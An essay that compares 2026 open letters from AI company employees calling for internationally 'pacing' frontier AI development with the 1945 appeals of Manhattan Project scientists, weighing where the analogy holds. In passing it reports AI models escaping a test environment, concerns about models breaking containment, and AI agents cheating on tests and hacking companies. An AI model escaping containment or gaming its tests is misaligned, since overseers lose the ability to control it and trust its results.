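The statement starts from AI companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. AI systems would then do much of the work of designing their successors, and AI's abilities might grow faster than people could understand or control. Society might need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The statement closes with one request, that the US government support an international effort to create "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means limiting how fast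 the most advanced AI is developed.

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said many of them had told him they did not want a pause. Their public comments are more divided. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path without "a near-future negotiated slowdown", while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic thought the current pace was not yet dangerous.

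A copy of the signatory list made on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly half the signers worked at Anthropic. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to Willison. Among them were:

- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders
- OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen
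- Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao
- Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon

Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) adds the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

Most employees did not sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask, who compared early signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, for a combined share of 4%. Mowshowitz noted that the share was far higher among the biggest names.

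Although employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, it was hardly a protest against their employers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI added that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

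It was also one of several appeals that month. Economists called for stronger AI regulation, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Nvidia and other technology firms urged the government not to ban open-source models.

### What the signers compared AI to

Seventy of the first-day signers left public comments. None of them names Franck or Szilárd, but three compare AI to nuclear technology.

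Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that the world was in a race towards a point where AI's ability to create better AI takes off "just like a runaway nuclear chain reaction". Gao expects each generation of AI to speed up work on the next, much as each split atom in a chain reaction releases particles that split more atoms. Gao fears that nobody will control this process, unlike the controlled reaction Fermi's team ran in Chicago, and concluded that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

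Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, said that Manhattan Project scientists feared their test might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere, "but chose to run a test detonation anyways". (They were actually worried about nitrogen, and their calculations indicated that it would not ignite.) Zhao thinks an arms race with China could lead governments and companies to take similarly excessive risks with AI. He uses the people who built the bomb as an example of recklessness under pressure and does not mention their colleagues who objected.

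Will Yager of Anthropic made the briefest of the three comparisons, writing that AI, like splitting the atom, could bring immense benefit and risk.

Other signers chose different precedents. Ullas Gargi of Meta called the treaty that protected the ozone layer "an inspiring model" for AI, and Teddy Lee of Anthropic wrote only that seat belts and speed limits save lives. The ozone treaty is the more obvious example of countries agreeing on controls that worked, since the talks on controlling atomic energy failed in 1946.

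### Warnings from September and October

The warnings became blunter in September. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, long known for expecting AI to develop gradually and safely, now saw a "meaningful risk" that people would soon lose control of AI permanently. He thought this could kill most of humanity and said he was moving to OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to help prevent it. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction was "a not unreasonable estimate", a day after one of Anthropic's leading safety researchers made a similar comment. Semafor does not report any of them drawing a comparison with 1945. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that more than 100 experts also called for independent oversight of the leading AI companies that month.

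On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter about AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. They wanted an international body to set standards for containing such systems and to keep a register of serious incidents. The register would eventually be public. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they also wanted developers to keep advanced models cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They did not think voluntary promises by the industry were enough. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told Nichols that the scientists were concerned about models "breaking containment during testing" (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

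The proposal partly resembles the Franck committee's plan for international inspectors, but neither news report quotes any reference to that plan. The October signers also came from the wider scientific community, so the letter, unlike *Pacing the Frontier*, was not an insider warning. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to human existence.

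### The commentators who draw the link

John Mark Hansen, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, makes the fullest case for the Met Lab scientists as a model, in *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* (The Atlantic, 2023). He names Szilárd, Franck and Rabinowitch and argues that people who create a revolutionary technology have the expertise and a moral duty to help society deal with its dangers.

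Hansen draws three lessons from the Chicago scientists. The first is that scientific knowledge cannot be withdrawn once someone has it, so Szilárd and his colleagues had to tell the country's leaders what was possible. The second is that the effects of a discovery can still be regulated, which is why the scientists wanted to demonstrate the bomb's power to Japan before attacking with it, and to design international institutions. The third is that civilians should make the major decisions in an open democratic process. Hansen compares private ownership of AI research to the Army's secrecy because both keep such decisions away from the public. A year later, *A Right to Warn* made a similar complaint about company secrets.

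He also notes that Franck, as a German officer in the First World War, served in the unit that introduced chlorine gas to the battlefield. Franck's friend Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, criticised him harshly for it, and Franck came to regret it deeply.

Almost all of Hansen's evidence that the scientists had influence comes from after the war. He credits them with helping to pass the McMahon Act and with later successes on test bans and arms control. He even suggests that the system they fostered helped make the 1945 bombings the only use of nuclear weapons in war. These are large claims, and he leaves out both the rejection of the Franck Report and the failure of international control in 1946. Hansen gives AI researchers a good reason to speak up, but his essay is poor evidence of whether officials will listen.

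Michael Posner, who directs a centre for business and human rights at New York University, emphasises the scientists' weakness in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, an August 2026 Forbes essay.

Posner writes that Manhattan Project scientists worried about their work "almost from the outset" but "felt impotent" because they had no authority to set limits. He sees AI researchers in a similar position today. The claim about early worry does not fit Szilárd, whom Posner introduces as co-author of the 1939 letter to Roosevelt, since Szilárd was still pressing for faster work on the bomb in January 1944. The claim about impotence fits the events of 1945 much better.

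Haydn Belfield, who studies AI policy, has used Szilárd for another purpose, as a caution about technological races.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded by Met Lab veterans, links the two periods more directly. In July 2026, its article *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reported on a meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican. The participants warned that combining AI with nuclear weapons was eroding human control over decisions about humanity's survival, and urged world leaders to halt both arms races.

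### Do the letters ask for too little?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, called *Pacing the Frontier* "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it played down the danger. He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about the safety of a bridge, he argued, it would close immediately, and nobody would introduce the problem by saying that better commutes were "not guaranteed". He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

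Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording too, but thought the statement would have lost many signatures if it had included the word "stop". He also defended its vagueness about the risks as a way to get more signatures, since people who disagreed about the danger could still agree to prepare for it. Szilárd faced the same choice in July 1945 and softened his petition so that more people would sign it.

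Tim Fist, another commentator, pointed out that the statement neither specified what form intervention should take nor gave lawmakers conclusive evidence of the risks. Mowshowitz agreed that both were missing but thought including them would have been a serious mistake.

One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that the statement would achieve anything. The reader argued that employee letters work when they put pressure on management, but this one was meant to change the policy of a government that did not want to give international bodies control over a key military technology. The reader was reminded of physicists who signed a letter against nuclear weapons and "just didn't end up being a very important voice". Another reader, who occasionally speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful, because officials know that they lack expertise and a credible public signal makes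 it easier for them to justify acting. The history partly supports both readers, since the 1945 appeals did not stop the bombing but the scientists' public campaign for civilian control succeeded a year later.

### What governments have done since July

In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, which has no formal means of enforcement. Reuters reported that in October the administration stopped blocking American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing. Neither step creates the international tools for pacing that the July signers requested.

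Other governments have responded differently to the same risks. Nichols noted that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate the testing and release of models and handle incident reports. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considered the EU's existing AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

It is hard to know how much any letter contributed to this. On 3 September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called for action in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). They opened with AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies, which they called "a warning shot to us all". Federal officials had also begun restricting the most advanced models about two months before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, and Altman was already discussing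 pacing with the White House in person.

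## How far does the comparison hold?

Toby Ord and Boaz Barak have both searched the history of the atomic bomb for lessons about AI. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, advised readers to treat that history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map. Barak (2023), in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, listed two differences between AI and the bomb and one similarity. Both wrote before AI company employees published their letters, so they compared the technologies rather than the warnings.

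### What matches

In both periods, the people giving the warning had built the technology and knew things about it that the public could not judge. The Franck Report described a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware", and *A Right to Warn* made a similar complaint about information that AI companies do not share. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because almost nobody outside the Manhattan Project knew about the bomb, while anyone can try an AI model. But outsiders cannot see how models behave inside the companies. In July 2026, the public learned from OpenAI itself that its models had escaped a test environment. According to Axios, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

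Fear of a rival also appears in both periods. The Franck Report called German work on a bomb "the main motivation" for the American scientists' work. The AI letters use rivalry to explain why no company can slow down alone, and do not discuss why the companies started.

The third match is the request for international control. The Franck committee wanted inspectors to account for each pound of uranium. *Pacing the Frontier* does not mention inspectors, although one signer, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, asked for "credible, verifiable international coordination" in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces. Inspectors can weigh uranium at the mine, but AI has no exact equivalent. Haydn Belfield, who sees the bomb mainly as a warning about races, has suggested tracking where computing power is and how it is used, and watching for leading researchers who stop publishing. Barak notes that during the war,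 physicists in Germany, Russia and Japan noticed that their American colleagues had stopped publishing and worked out that the United States had a large fission project. But Barak also expects people to find much more efficient ways of training AI. If they do, computing power will be harder to police than ore.

### Which letter resembles which appeal

*We Will Not Be Divided* is closer to Szilárd's petition, because both ask for limits on use. The petition opposed using the bomb unless the surrender terms had been published and Japan had refused them. Part of the 2026 letter is also conditional. As quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, it objects to models "autonomously killing people without human oversight", which does not rule out weapons with some human oversight.

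One weakness of such conditions, as events in 1945 showed, is that a government can interpret them generously. In late July the Allies publicly demanded Japan's surrender in the Potsdam Declaration, and Truman later said that he had given due warning. Ord objects that the declaration did not mention a new kind of weapon and that it insisted on unconditional surrender. But the petition had not asked for any mention of the weapon. Although Truman never saw the petition, he could have claimed to have met much of its first request before bombing Hiroshima. A condition such as "human oversight" is at least as open to generous interpretation.

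The 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* is closer to the Franck Report. Both argue that no country will hold back alone, and both ask for a way for countries to do so together. But the Franck committee tied its plan to a decision the government had to make within weeks. *Pacing the Frontier* names no decision or date, so a government can welcome it without acting.

*A Right to Warn* asked for permission to speak, so it does not closely resemble either appeal. Its closest parallel from the 1940s is Szilárd's attempt to get his petition declassified.

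### Differences that change the odds

The 1945 appeals concerned a nearly finished weapon, and the President could have granted the petition's request with one order. Most AI letters concern continued development. Slowing it would take many decisions by several companies and more than one government, so the letters are less likely to succeed. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with, but persuading two governments is still harder than persuading one. However, AI researchers have more time. The Chicago scientists had to make all their attempts in the few months before Hiroshima, whereas an AI letter that fails this year can be followed by another next year.

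Barak points to another difference that also counts against the AI letters. An atomic bomb can only destroy, while it is hard to think of a goal that AI could not help with. A more capable system is sometimes also safer, as with self-driving cars. A government that restrains AI therefore gives up benefits that its voters want. Ord was more hopeful in 2022. He thought the arms race might be milder because AI was not a weapon and the world was not on the brink of total war. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic four years later makes the claim that AI is not a weapon look weaker.

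Secrecy hurt the petition badly. Roosevelt had reserved nuclear policy for a small committee, and Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord considers this a large mistake, because the scientists had thought harder about the bomb's consequences than the politicians had. Groves also limited what each worker knew. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History points out that this reduced the number of possible signers, since many people on the project did not know they were making a bomb. The petition then had to pass through the officials its signers wanted overruled. AI letters are public from the first day, so officials cannot keep them secret. This makes the letters much more likely to be considered, though not necessarily favourably.

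Some of that secrecy could return, as the Google employees who opposed classified military work in April 2026 feared. According to ICTbusiness, they included more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers.

The AI letters have an even clearer advantage in the seniority of their signatories. By job title, 22 of the 70 people who signed Szilard's final petition were junior scientists, research assistants or support staff, and another 16 were associates. The most powerful physicists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, had instead endorsed military use, so officials could say that they had consulted the scientists. In 2026 a chief executive and several chief scientists signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Officials can still reject their advice, but cannot easily dismiss it as the view of people with little standing in the field.

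However, those executives have a financial stake in AI, and the Chicago scientists had no comparable stake in the bomb. When the leading companies ask for help in slowing everyone down, a sceptic may suspect them of protecting their position. Mowshowitz complains that critics dismiss such efforts as profit-seeking. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* observed that the statement came days after the same companies had championed openness. The companies also cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, another signer, pointed out that doing so would raise antitrust problems.

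On balance, working for a company makes a warning easier to give, although it also makes the warning harder to believe. AI employees personally risk less than the physicists did. The Army could threaten a scientist with prosecution under the Espionage Act or the loss of a security clearance, while AI staff mostly risk their jobs and their stock. Their employers can also turn down a government contract, though the government may punish them for it, as it did Anthropic.

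Barak's remaining contrast is that nobody can predict future AI systems the way physicists predicted the bomb. The physicists estimated with pen and paper how much uranium it would need and roughly how large the explosion would be, and the government approved the project mainly on the strength of such calculations. Barak calls it "cargo cult science" to fill the gap with percentages from opinion polls of scientists. The disagreement among experts that Soares described, from a 2% chance of disaster to more than 90%, makes an AI warning less likely to succeed, because an official who prefers to wait can find an expert who is less worried.

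But the physicists' estimates were rougher than this contrast suggests. According to Ord, a British report of 1941 underestimated the explosion by a factor of about four and the cost of the plant by a factor of more than forty. The Franck committee thought a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be possible in ten years, but the one that destroyed much of Nagasaki eight weeks later was equal to about 21,000 tons. Even in 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo was three times as powerful as its designers had predicted.

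The Franck committee and the Scientific Panel agreed that the bomb would be terrible but disagreed about how Russia and Japan would react. Nobody could calculate those reactions, so better physics would not have made the Franck Report succeed.

### The race with Germany

Belfield's main lesson from Szilárd concerns an earlier document, the letter Szilárd prepared for Einstein to send to Roosevelt in August 1939. Fear of a German bomb prompted the letter, which stated that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium would almost certainly be possible in the immediate future.

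Germany had a nuclear project, but in 1942 it decided against a crash programme. Belfield argues that the scientists were therefore rushing to beat one that did not exist, and may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. He suggests that international control might have stood a better chance if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. He sees the same pattern in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans rushed to build long-range missiles to catch up with the Soviet Union, which turned out to have only four. He fears that people who care about AI safety will one day back an all-out American project because they wrongly believe China has one.

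Ord judges the race with Germany more kindly than Belfield does. Germany's bomb project began with stronger political backing than the American one, and Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb, so it could have afforded a serious attempt. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew in 1939. The two differ mostly in which part of the story they stress.

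Ord's account also reduces the importance of the letter. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee that Ord describes as badly run and short of money. When the British sent their 1941 report, the committee's head filed it without showing it to his scientists. Large-scale support came only after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and won over Lawrence. The American programme spent more than a hundred times as much in its last three years as in the three before. So Szilárd's letter did not launch the sprint by itself. Belfield's broader point still holds, because fear of Germany had driven the British work too.

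The lesson about exaggerating a rival applies much less well to the appeals of 1945. The scientists knew by then that Germany was out of the race, and the Szilárd Petition said so. They were worried about a future race with the Soviet Union, which did take place. People who cite Szilárd against exaggerating a rival are referring to a document written six years before the one cited in favour of international control.

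The situation in AI only partly resembles that of 1939. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta compete openly and sell what they build. It is harder to know how fast a foreign rival is moving and whether it would refuse an agreement. Germany did have a nuclear project, but the physicists overestimated its size. If the tools for pacing AI included ways to check on other countries' work, they would supply the kind of information the physicists lacked in 1942.

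### Resigning instead of petitioning

One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos when the reason for the race disappeared. A Pole who had come with the British team, he had already been shaken in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He asked to go home after it became clear, by the end of that year, that the Germans had abandoned their project. According to The New York Review of Books, an American intelligence team had found evidence in Strasbourg that there was no large-scale German effort.

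*Rotblat Account* describes how security officers responded with a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of it was invented, and the head of intelligence conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed on Christmas Eve, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

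Rotblat's silence meant his departure could not persuade anyone else. He later asked himself why so few colleagues had left too. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide.

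Rotblat's resignation led to more in the long run. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) describes how he worked with Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, to plan a meeting of Western and Soviet scientists. The meeting took place in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957. It brought together 22 scientists from ten countries, including Szilárd, and grew into a lasting series of conferences on arms control.

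An AI researcher who resigns today can usually explain why publicly. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes campaigning for months against a military AI deal and asking senior, respected people to help, though nearly all of them declined. Publishing such an account makes a resignation more useful than Rotblat's was in 1944, but it does not remove the reasons Rotblat's colleagues had for staying.

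### Openness and the value of a lead

Barak thinks Niels Bohr and others were right to want more openness between countries about atomic research and to want the bomb kept as a last resort. Secrecy about the general facts did not prevent an arms race. Stalin had approved a Soviet project in 1942, and the bombing of Hiroshima led him to massively increase its resources. After the war, secrecy made things worse, because inflated estimates of Soviet strength helped the Americans who wanted a hydrogen bomb.

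This evidence shows more clearly that secrecy failed than that openness would have worked. Ord makes a similar point about Bohr's plan to bring the Soviets in as partners before the bomb was used. He thinks the plan risked little, since Soviet spies already had the secrets, but is unsure how much it would have done to avoid the Cold War. Barak also distinguishes general facts from technical details. Details about reactors and the implosion bomb probably saved the Soviets two years. *A Right to Warn* similarly asked for freedom to discuss risks but accepted that trade secrets should stay protected.

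Barak is much less encouraging about slowing down. He expects that people will eventually build whatever they can, and that a pause would mostly let several competitors arrive at the same time. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz used to agree, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers. He now thinks an extra six months might decide the outcome. This answers Barak only if short delays matter, and *Pacing the Frontier* asks only for the option to buy time.

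People who want to race ahead can quote the Franck Report too. The report argued that if international control looked unlikely, keeping the bomb hidden would "substantially increase the lead" of the United States and strengthen its hand in an arms race or a later negotiation. This resembles the familiar argument that America should get as far ahead as possible in AI and bargain from there. Dario Amodei's position combines both sides of the report. He signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Willison notes that in the same month he warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's. He also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model.

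The passage supports the case for racing less than it seems to. The committee's plan depended on keeping other countries unsure whether the bomb worked, but AI companies release their models, so every rival can see that they work. The plan was already failing in 1945. According to Ord, Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets a detailed description of the implosion bomb in October 1944, eight months before the committee wrote its report.
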